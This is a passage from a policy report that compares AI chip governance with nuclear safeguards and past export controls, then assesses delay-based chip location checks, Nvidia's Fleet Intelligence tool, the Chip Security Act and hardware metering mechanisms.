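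In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare several designs without choosing one. One design, which they call "NPT+", is a non-proliferation regime with agreed rules on how its members may use the technology. They consider this the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. Another design adapts the Baruch Plan's idea of a single international body, which would lead AI development. It would need less intrusive monitoring than a ban enforced everywhere by inspectors, since the body could deter rivals by staying far ahead. But states would have to give up some sovereignty, and governments could not agree to that in 1946, even for a weapon whose power they had just seen.

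Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is software and that too many people use it. The usual reply is to control chips, which are physical, as the IAEA controls uranium and plutonium. Sastry and colleagues accept this only in part, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect than fissile material, and because the release of a model's weights has no close nuclear parallel. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, has stayed at 8 kg since the 1970s because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. If bomb-makers had improved at even the slowest rate that Barnett cites for AI developers, 8 kg would have become 0.14 grams in ten years. An AI treaty that copied the fixed quantity would need a procedure for changing it, and members who could not agree on an eight-page text in 2026 might struggle to use one.

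Mass civilian use of AI also changes the bargain. Most people never handle nuclear material, so a government could accept strict controls on it without its citizens noticing. Billions of people use AI or soon will, which makes access to it a better inducement than access to reactors was, but also makes exclusion harder to enforce and more resented.

The leading role of private firms could make AI easier to govern. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a company has to obey the law wherever it does business, while a state can often break a treaty without being punished. Even a country with no AI industry can fine a multinational billions of dollars. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that firms will keep their leading role, because governments may take over the technology once they see how powerful it is. The United States did not have the option of governing nuclear weapons through private firms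 in 1945, because the state already owned the bomb programme.

An AI agency would also have to inspect different countries, starting with the United States and China. The IAEA mainly monitors states without nuclear weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that great powers have never submitted to inspections as invasive. The START treaties came closest, letting American and Russian inspectors visit each other's missile bases, but they limited weapons that both sides already had in abundance. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* adds that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from punishment, and the United States and China both have one.

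Belfield answers two further objections. The first is that governments do not agree on the risks of AI as they did on nuclear risks in 1957, and he replies that international summits and scientific reports can help to build agreement. The second is that the IAEA has failed, and he replies that, according to most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards and monitoring for violations. He also expects an AI agency's powers to grow step by step. The IAEA's powers grew this way, from individual reactors to all of a state's declared material and then, after Iraq, to undeclared sites, but the growth took forty years and several near-disasters.

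The nuclear analogy is least encouraging on timing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb and 19 years after the first Soviet one. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They see no comparable understanding between the leading AI powers yet. If AI governance followed the nuclear timeline, starting with a speech like Eisenhower's in 2027, an international agency would open in 2031 and a treaty would be ready to sign in 2042, but American leverage over the best chips may not last much beyond 2030.

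The first conditions on reactor sales took less than two years, however, and needed no agreement with the rival superpower. A similar sequence for AI would start with conditions on chip sales and data-centre access, then hand the checking to a body that buyers and competing suppliers could also use. The American rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China took only the first step. It set conditions that only the United States enforced, and they lapsed in practice when the sales stopped.

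## Historical evidence from controls on civilian technology

Far more companies want AI chips than ever wanted uranium enrichment plants. Controls on ordinary commercial products may therefore be a better guide than nuclear safeguards to how buyers and rivals respond when a government attaches conditions to a popular product. The United States tried such controls on industrial goods, satellites, encryption and telephone networks.

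### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated a technology embargo against communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The embargo worked, as far as it did, because CoCom's members made most of the advanced goods that the Soviet bloc wanted. CoCom had no treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on technical specifications for three lists of goods (munitions, atomic energy and industrial), and each government wrote some version of the lists into its own law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), the consensus rule in practice let any member, most often the United States, veto another member's exports. France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more interested in selling goods than in restricting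 them.

In November 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, CoCom's 17 members agreed to disband it, end the veto and let each government decide its own exports, but they kept the control lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, members continued to use the lists under national law after CoCom closed in March 1994, until new ones took effect in November 1996. The atomic list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and a narrower list of "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses) replaced the industrial one.

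The Wassenaar Arrangement began with 33 members, including Russia, which had been a main target of CoCom's export controls. It restrains its members very little. A member may sell an item that another has refused to sell, as long as it notifies the others within 60 days. In 1999 the United States proposed banning this "undercutting", but Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the proposal.

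Members still need consensus to change the lists, and Russia has used this to keep new technologies off them. Expelling Russia would require Russia's own vote, according to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024). The European Union had no authority to set general export controls outside the international regimes, so its member states made matching commitments to one another, and the European Commission then added the blocked items to the EU list. The latest round took effect on 20 November 2026 (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026) and extends the controls to some data-centre chips with about a tenth of an H100's rated performance.

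The control lists are still in use more than thirty years after CoCom's veto ended, and most changes to the EU's list still follow what the regimes agree. This is good evidence that shared definitions can last, but not that they can be updated fast enough for AI, since an AI treaty would have to change its thresholds far more often than Wassenaar changes its lists. CoCom also ended because its target disappeared, so its history is not evidence of how an embargo would fare if the target learned to make the goods itself.

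### Satellites sold as free of American parts

In 1996 the US government moved commercial communications satellites from its munitions list to the Commerce Department's lighter export rules. The same year, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. American companies allegedly helped Chinese engineers find the cause of this failure and an earlier one, and Congress feared that the advice would improve Chinese missiles. In 1998 Congress passed a law returning the satellites to the munitions list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

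The United States had leverage because it led in making satellites and their parts. Milbank's *ITAR Reform* explains that any foreign product containing a controlled American part became subject to ITAR itself. One component could therefore put a European satellite costing hundreds of millions of dollars under American licensing. The French company Alcatel Space responded by marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, starting in 2002. This response, in which customers or rivals replace a controlled product with one that lacks the controlled part, is called design-out.

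Sources disagree on how much business American manufacturers lost. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, reports a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory and adds later data from the Satellite Industry Association. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* starts from a higher American share, and Breaking Defense cites the think tank CSIS for a steeper fall.

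| Estimate of the US share of the satellite market | Before the 1998 law took effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force study, in Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% |
| CSIS, in Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% (by 2008) |
| Industry association, in Hoffner | not given | 69% (2013) |

These figures almost certainly don't all measure the same thing. Some may include satellite sales to the Pentagon, which foreign rivals could not win. All three pairs show a large fall, but the last row shows a recovery while the munitions rules were still in force.

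Hoffner gives good reasons to doubt that ITAR-free satellites caused the fall. Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, which is often at least three years after the order, so much of the revenue from 1996–98 came from satellites ordered under the older munitions rules. The first ITAR-free satellite did not launch until April 2005, too late to explain much of the decline that the Air Force study measured over 2002–05. The telecommunications bust of the early 2000s had also bankrupted American satellite companies such as Iridium and Globalstar. Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's line, had dropped its ITAR-free range by 2013. Investigators found that its best-selling ITAR-free model had always contained controlled American parts.

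US export rules probably drove away some satellite buyers without ruining the industry. Arabsat and Telesat Canada, both traditional buyers of American satellites, went to the European manufacturer Astrium, partly to avoid the licensing, according to The Space Review. In a US government survey covering 2009 to 2012, 257 respondents said that export rules had led foreign organisations to design out or avoid American products. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to report such losses, but their estimate of lost sales, between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years, is modest enough to be believable.

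Market share measures the cost of the controls but not whether they held China back. In the years after 1999, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to the American rules and turned to European and Israeli suppliers instead. China also developed its own model, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, which uses satellites as a test case for AI, concludes that controls can delay a determined rival but not stop it, and that they work best when production is geographically concentrated.

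The State and Defense departments had concluded by 2011 that most of the control was unnecessary, as Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) reported. Because the rule was in a statute, Congress had to pass another law to change it. The change took effect in November 2014 and left the ban on sales to China in place.

Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, now calls it a mistake. In a November 2026 Townhall article, he cites it as a reason to oppose bills in Congress that would tighten chip export controls and require security mechanisms in chips. The comparison is fair for a rule that delays every sale to an ally but weaker for a chip feature that buyers barely notice. Buyers who distrust the feature might still look for other suppliers, as some Chinese buyers of AI chips already do.

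### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but the law classed it as a munition for export. Any company that wanted to sell one product worldwide needed a licence from the State Department, and the government would not license encryption that it could not break. In April 1993 it offered to let companies export strong encryption if they used the Clipper chip, which gave the government a copy of the key.

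When two people spoke over Clipper telephones, each call had its own 80-bit key. Before the chips would decrypt anything, they exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the serial number of the sending chip, a copy of the call's key locked with a second key unique to that chip, and a checksum, a short number with which the receiving chip tested whether the block was genuine:

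$$32\ \text{(serial number)} + 80\ \text{(locked key)} + 16\ \text{(checksum)} = 128\ \text{bits}$$

Police with a wiretap would capture the block, read the serial number and ask two agencies for the two halves of that chip's key.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip could check only the 16-bit checksum, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could keep feeding random blocks to a chip until it accepted one, then send that block with the call. The other telephone would work normally, and the police would recover a useless key. A 32-bit checksum would have made the search 65,536 times longer.

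In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) thinks that Clipper would have failed even if he had not discovered a flaw in it. The stored keys would have been an attractive target for thieves, and Clipper required a special chip for encryption that software was starting to provide almost for free. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it, a telephone device that sold for over $1,000. As an incentive, the government promised to buy a large quantity. By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up and relaxed the export rules that were its main leverage.

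Governance features in AI chips would not face the same competition from software, because nobody can train a large model without the chips. Competition would have to come from another chipmaker. Blaze's attack is more directly relevant because it used only the chip's ordinary interface and required no tampering with the hardware. A feature that resists physical interference could therefore still fail because of a short checksum or another design weakness.

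### Export ciphers after the export rules

The rules behind Clipper also shaped the software that secures web traffic. American companies could export encryption with short keys, so the designers of the web's security protocol included an "export mode" that either side could request. When strong encryption became legal to export, the mode stayed because some programs still depended on it.

In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using export-grade encryption, then break its 512-bit key. Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) estimated that breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. About 12 percent of popular sites appeared vulnerable, including the public site of the National Security Agency (NSA), which had helped weaken exportable encryption in the 1990s.

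The Logjam attack, announced two months later, exploited a different method of agreeing a key, which uses a large prime number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains why old equipment made the attack easy. Most of the work of breaking a key depends only on the prime, and 92 percent of the popular sites that still accepted export-strength keys of this kind used one of two 512-bit primes. The researchers spent a week on calculations for each prime, after which they could break a typical connection in about 70 seconds.

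The attacker requested these weak keys from the server on behalf of modern browsers, which never requested them themselves. The server's signed reply did not specify which mode it was for, so the browser accepted the weak prime as a normal one. In early 2015, 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes, and Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1 percent of servers still supported the export version.

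The weak mode stayed in software for about fifteen years after the policy ended because nobody was responsible for removing it. The export rules specified how weak a product had to be but set no date for software makers to remove that mode.

### Wiretaps that intruders found

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994, which is still in force, requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that they can carry out court-ordered interception. The law relies on legal authority over domestic carriers, not on a technical lead, so foreign competitors could not weaken it the way a foreign chipmaker could weaken controls on chips.

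In 2024 a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications companies. A joint statement from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) confirmed that the intruders had copied information subject to court-ordered requests. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that about 80 companies in the United States and abroad were affected.

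CALEA probably did not let the intruders in. A senior FBI official told reporters that they had reached the interception systems but had not necessarily entered through them. At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network first. But CALEA did ensure that, once inside, they could find systems revealing whom the American authorities were watching. Federal officials responded by recommending that Americans use encrypted communications, according to ASIS International. Clipper would have opened that kind of protection to wiretaps.

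### What the five cases can support

CoCom's lists stayed in use after the American veto ended because each member had written them into its own law and had its own offices license exports under them. Nuclear safeguards lasted for a similar reason. An AI rule that several governments run should therefore last longer than one that Washington runs alone, although the allies' independence also made CoCom's controls weaker.

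The satellite rule and Clipper were both American conditions on products that customers could get elsewhere in some form. Buyers looked for alternatives when the condition made the product slow to buy, expensive or untrustworthy. For AI chips, the risk of design-out is therefore smaller while rival chips are much worse, and it grows as they improve. If several chipmaking countries imposed a condition together, buyers would have fewer alternatives.

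Export ciphers and CALEA show two ways in which a deliberate opening becomes a danger. Export mode stayed in the software after it had lost its purpose, while CALEA attracts spies because of the purpose it still serves. Neither case is a reason to reject every feature that a government might want in a chip. An intruder could learn something useful by reading a chip's location, but could do far more damage by switching the chip off remotely. Export mode had no expiry date, and governments could reduce the risk of a chip feature outliving its purpose by setting a date after which it lapses unless they renew it.

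Five cases cannot establish how often any of this happens. The United States led all of them, and Clipper and the export ciphers came from the same policy, so they count for less than two independent cases. People also remember controls that failed embarrassingly and rarely write about those that worked quietly or that companies removed on time. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* adds another failure, saying that American machine tool makers went out of business after the government tightened controls in the 1980s. But the example was chosen to criticise controls, and Japanese manufacturers were already taking their customers.

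The cases also differ in too many ways to compare cleanly. CoCom was multilateral, but it also denied goods to an enemy, while the satellite rule burdened allies. If CoCom had required Canada to wait months for an American licence, its members might also have redesigned their products to avoid American parts. The history is therefore more useful for identifying ways a chip rule could fail than for predicting whether a particular rule will.

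## Evidence from deployment: checking where chips are

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to run software that verifies where their chips are. Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for all advanced AI chips sold abroad. Of the chip features that governments might want, location checking is the closest to routine use, and its immediate purpose is to catch smugglers. An export licence names a destination, but a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Georgetown research centre CSET. BIS, which enforces the export rules, learns about diverted chips from trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers.

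### Timing a signal

GPS is a poor way to check where a dishonest owner's chips are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, notes that someone can fake a GPS signal for about $200, and that real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. IAPS prefers delay-based verification, which relies on the fact that a signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond. The check has four steps.

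1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which proves which chip replied. The owner cannot reuse an old reply, because each challenge is new.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

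If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the chip is at most this far away:

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100\,t\ \text{km}$$

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there, regardless of the location in the owner's paperwork.

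Delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. Cables bend, network equipment holds messages up, and the chip needs time to sign, with every millisecond of signing adding 100 km to the bound. An owner cannot make a signal from Shanghai arrive sooner than physics allows. IAPS warns that a private fibre line could beat the delays expected on ordinary networks. This would fool a verifier who had calibrated the system to ordinary traffic, but not one who used the physical limit. The round trip to Shanghai takes 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond.

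IAPS therefore treats proving that a chip is outside a restricted country as easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. One fast reply from the chip to a landmark far enough from China's border shows that the chip is outside China. To find a chip, a verifier has to combine delays from several landmarks, and an owner who slows the replies can distort the estimate.

It is harder to confirm that a chip is outside China when it is near the border. A landmark 150 km from China would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which opposes the idea, points out that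 smugglers could put chips where the estimate is ambiguous.

### What the check misses

A good reply to a location check does not show who is using the chip or what they are doing with it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its replies would look the same in both cases. So the new American rule on renting chips remotely has to rely on cloud companies' customer records.

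The check also cannot locate a chip that is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the check reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. A smuggler could also keep a chip permanently offline. The landmarks would then receive no reply, which is suspicious only if someone has a register of the chips that should be replying.

Many silent chips would not have been smuggled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has exported 100,000 chips, that smugglers have taken 1,000 of them and keep them offline, and that 3 percent of the rest are offline on any given day for repairs or other ordinary reasons. About 2,970 legitimate chips are then silent, so only about one silent chip in four is smuggled. If investigators wait a month and only 0.3 percent of the legitimate chips are still silent, the smuggled share rises to 77 percent. Waiting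 makes the leads much better, but it gives smugglers a month to disappear.

Theft of the key would be worse, because the check would then give a false answer. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A computer in Singapore could then sign for a chip in Shanghai and reply as quickly as if the chip were in Singapore. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware "fingerprint" instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. Those tests are weak evidence of how the method would work on millions of chips, or against someone trying to imitate a fingerprint.

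IAPS thinks that combining the check with a central register would make large-scale location faking impractical for most non-state adversaries. Those would include the middlemen who do much of the smuggling. The combination offers less assurance against China's government, which has the resources to extract keys if it wants the chips badly enough.

### What Nvidia has deployed

Engineers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they used servers on Google's cloud as landmarks, which suggests a working system would not need a purpose-built network. The demonstration showed that existing chips can sign replies in the way the method needs, but not how the system would perform against an owner trying to cheat.

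Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 to help customers monitor the health of their chips, and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, which collects readings from the chips without changing anything. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so this restriction is probably a product choice rather than a hardware limit.

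The November announcement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They must use the tool so they can show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to only some overseas providers.

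Nvidia also has not explained exactly how the tool will establish location in an audit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays along with data from the servers, but other accounts do not mention delays. The difference matters because a dishonest customer might be able to change a location that came from something like its network address.

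It is also unclear who receives the data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites TechCrunch's report that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. TecnoAndroid says the readings go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Both could be true if Nvidia hosts the service but only the customer can see the results. The customer also has to install the tool, and someone running smuggled chips in Shanghai has no reason to. Fleet Intelligence can help an honest company prove that its chips are in place, but an auditor could use it to expose a dishonest one only by comparing the results with a list of chips.

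The tool's reach is small so far. Huang's figures imply that Nvidia had shipped about seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 chips are at most 1.4 percent of the total. Adoption may spread quickly now that access to chips could depend on it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, worried that the new export rules would slow honest business but said his company would gladly use the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

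### Two diversion cases

On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Delay-based checks are best at catching this kind of diversion. If the servers were online with their keys intact, a landmark in Malaysia would have measured a delay of at least 38 milliseconds instead of a few. If they were offline, a register would have shown that they had never replied from Malaysia. Either result could have led investigators to Gigabyte's customer months earlier.

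Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is a harder case. Infobae reports that it is under criminal investigation in the United States for allegedly smuggling chips to China, and that it says it obeys export law and will cooperate. A location check could reveal that chips had been moved to China, but it would not detect Chinese companies renting chips that stayed in a declared data centre.

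Ownership can also hide a chip's real user. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced chips to China through universities, Southeast Asian intermediaries and layers of companies that obscured the buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the intermediaries' shipments came to $13.4 million over 2022–2025. The companies that obscured the buyer were the largest category. One importer whose ownership C4ADS mapped had handled chips worth $4.6 billion, and even a perfect location check would not reveal who owned it.

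### Whether it can work, and at what cost

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed mandatory tracking as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips and is a cosponsor of the tracking bill, says Nvidia told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

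Foster's account is the recollection of one politician with a stake in the issue, but other evidence supports it. Reuters reported in 2025 that independent technical experts agreed with him that the technology was readily available, much of it already in Nvidia's chips. Eighteen days after Foster described the conversations, Nvidia announced its own requirement. The H100 demonstration also makes it hard to call the technology "untested". But nobody has run location checks on millions of chips or against determined smugglers, so the association's doubts may be justified under those conditions.

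In September 2026, CSET assessed whether physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the delay-based check, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up the leads that ping-based verification produces.

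Because the result holds in every scenario, it does not depend on any one of the assumptions that CSET varied. But it comes from a model, and no regulator has yet run such a system and counted the smuggled chips it found. Tavenner reports that Feldgoise and his colleagues expect the check to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but think it is impossible to know how much.

Checking chip locations looks inexpensive. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer attributes a larger estimate to IAPS. In that estimate, 100 to 500 new landmark servers would cost about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The estimate of less than $1 million may assume a narrower system or existing servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 270 Blackwell chips at $46,000 each.

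The security risks are harder to estimate. CSET considered putting the signing function in software, firmware or hardware. Software would be cheapest but least secure, and hardware would be most secure but could not cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, as a compromise. R Street objects that this would open a network path into the protected part of the chip, which is meant to keep customers' data safe from outsiders. But chips that support remote attestation already answer challenges from outside, so the path would not be entirely new. R Street also warns that attackers could flood the landmarks with traffic. This seems harder to dismiss, since a blocked landmark would make compliant chips look suspicious.

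### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it could reliably check whether anyone had diverted them. It would also have to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, or when there were signs of tampering.

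The original deadline for both was 180 days. Commerce would then assess stronger mechanisms and could require them up to about four years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, chips might not need the stronger mechanisms until December 2030, around when the American lead in chipmaking may start to weaken.

The bill does not require delay-based verification, so Commerce could instead accept periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that audits announced in advance give cheaters time to move the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. Eastland describes the version going into the defence act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET judged that inventory tools were not secure enough, so the law's effect will depend heavily on which methods Commerce accepts.

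Under the committee's version, Commerce may keep a record of each chip's location and user but does not have to. Such a record would make it informative when a chip fails to report. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft, says that nothing in the Act shall be construed as directing Commerce to require remote off switches. This appears to leave open whether Commerce could require them under its other powers. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, makes a stronger claim in *The Chip Security Act*, saying that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Foster plans a separate bill next year under which chips would need a licence to run.

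Congress is considering the Chip Security Act alongside two bills on denying chips and equipment to China. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that it would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. Under the MATCH Act, American officials would negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking tools to China and then impose American controls on foreign companies, which might prolong the chokepoint. Of the three, only the Chip Security Act would build a way to check where chips are that could still work after the chokepoint had weakened.

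All three bills are part of the negotiations over the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed to go into the final package, according to Eastland. At that point negotiators had not published the final text, and Congress had not passed it.

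### How long a location check stays useful

A location check covers only chips from makers who cooperate, for as long as those chips run. If Commerce requires a mechanism from December 2027, older Nvidia chips could also be covered if their owners install a firmware update. Chips without the mechanism would matter less each year, because sales of new chips are growing so quickly. A chip's key lasts as long as the chip, but somebody has to run the landmarks, maintain the list of keys and fix security flaws for that long.

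New chipmakers limit the check more than old chips do, because an American rule will not make Huawei's chips reply to American landmarks. If Chinese companies made more chips, the check would be just as accurate on Nvidia's chips, but it would cover a smaller share of the world's compute and matter less to Washington. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Transformer that the strategy makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips.

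Better algorithms would not affect the signal timing used to check a chip's location, and the check works as well on one chip as on 100,000. But better algorithms would make the check less valuable, because a smuggler would need fewer chips to train the same model, so a smaller diversion would do as much harm.

The low cost makes it easier to justify building the check now. In the earlier worked decision, a tool that cost 1 unit needed a 59 percent chance of lasting until a government needed it. At 0.1 units, with everything else the same, it would need a chance of about 33 percent, just above the 30 percent chance that the chokepoint itself survives. This leaves out the cost of driving buyers away, which could be much larger than the cost of servers.

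Transformer notes the concern that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. To address this kind of competition, the July 2025 draft would require Commerce to assess foreign chips every year and allow it to extend its export rules to cover them. If that failed and the volume of foreign chips was undermining the Act's goals, Commerce could waive all the Act's requirements. The government could therefore stop requiring location checks just as the chokepoint weakened, even though every Nvidia chip with a working key could still reply.

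## Engineering assessments of chips that meter, license or enforce

A location check uses security features that Nvidia's recent chips already have. Some proposals would require chips to do more, such as count the operations they perform, stop working when a licence runs out, or block certain kinds of work. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester criticises policy writers for discussing such features without asking whether anyone can build them, what they would cost and which attackers they could withstand. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use.

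### Twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale

Some mechanisms appear on more than one step, because a simple version is ready and a stronger one is not.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud providers' usage records, coarse monitoring of electricity use, physical inspection, export controls, reports of large training runs |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks in software |
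| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Metering on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments sign |

Software that analyses power draw and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on developers who disguise their training.

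Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. The paper names six as the core of treaty verification and rates four of them "requires R&D": metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches. The other two are physical inspection, which is ready, and controls on the chip supply chain, which are partly in force. The finding therefore applies mainly to devices that would let rival states check each other without admitting inspectors. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, with no expert panel, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than they admit.

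### Reusing the counters already on the chip

The cheapest way to meter a chip is to read the counters it already has. An H100 keeps running totals of its floating-point operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips. A designer could add firmware that takes a maximum from a signed licence and slows the chip once its usage reaches that limit. Ansari describes offline licensing, a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

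The licence can arrive by any route, including a memory stick, so the chip need not be online. *Resourced Authority* (2026) specifies a similar split between a slow process that issues licences and a fast local one that counts and caps usage. It adds that a licence has to use a unit the hardware can count, such as operations, tokens (the pieces of text a model handles) or running time. Hardware counters cannot show whether the chip's work did any harm.

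Counting the operations in a whole training run is harder than reading one chip's counter, because thousands of chips pass results back and forth and the same work can be counted twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example in which chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and returns it with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations when the two chips did only 3,000. The paper proposes sending a signed log of each chip's contribution with the data, which today's counters do not do, so that A adds only B's 1,000 to its total.

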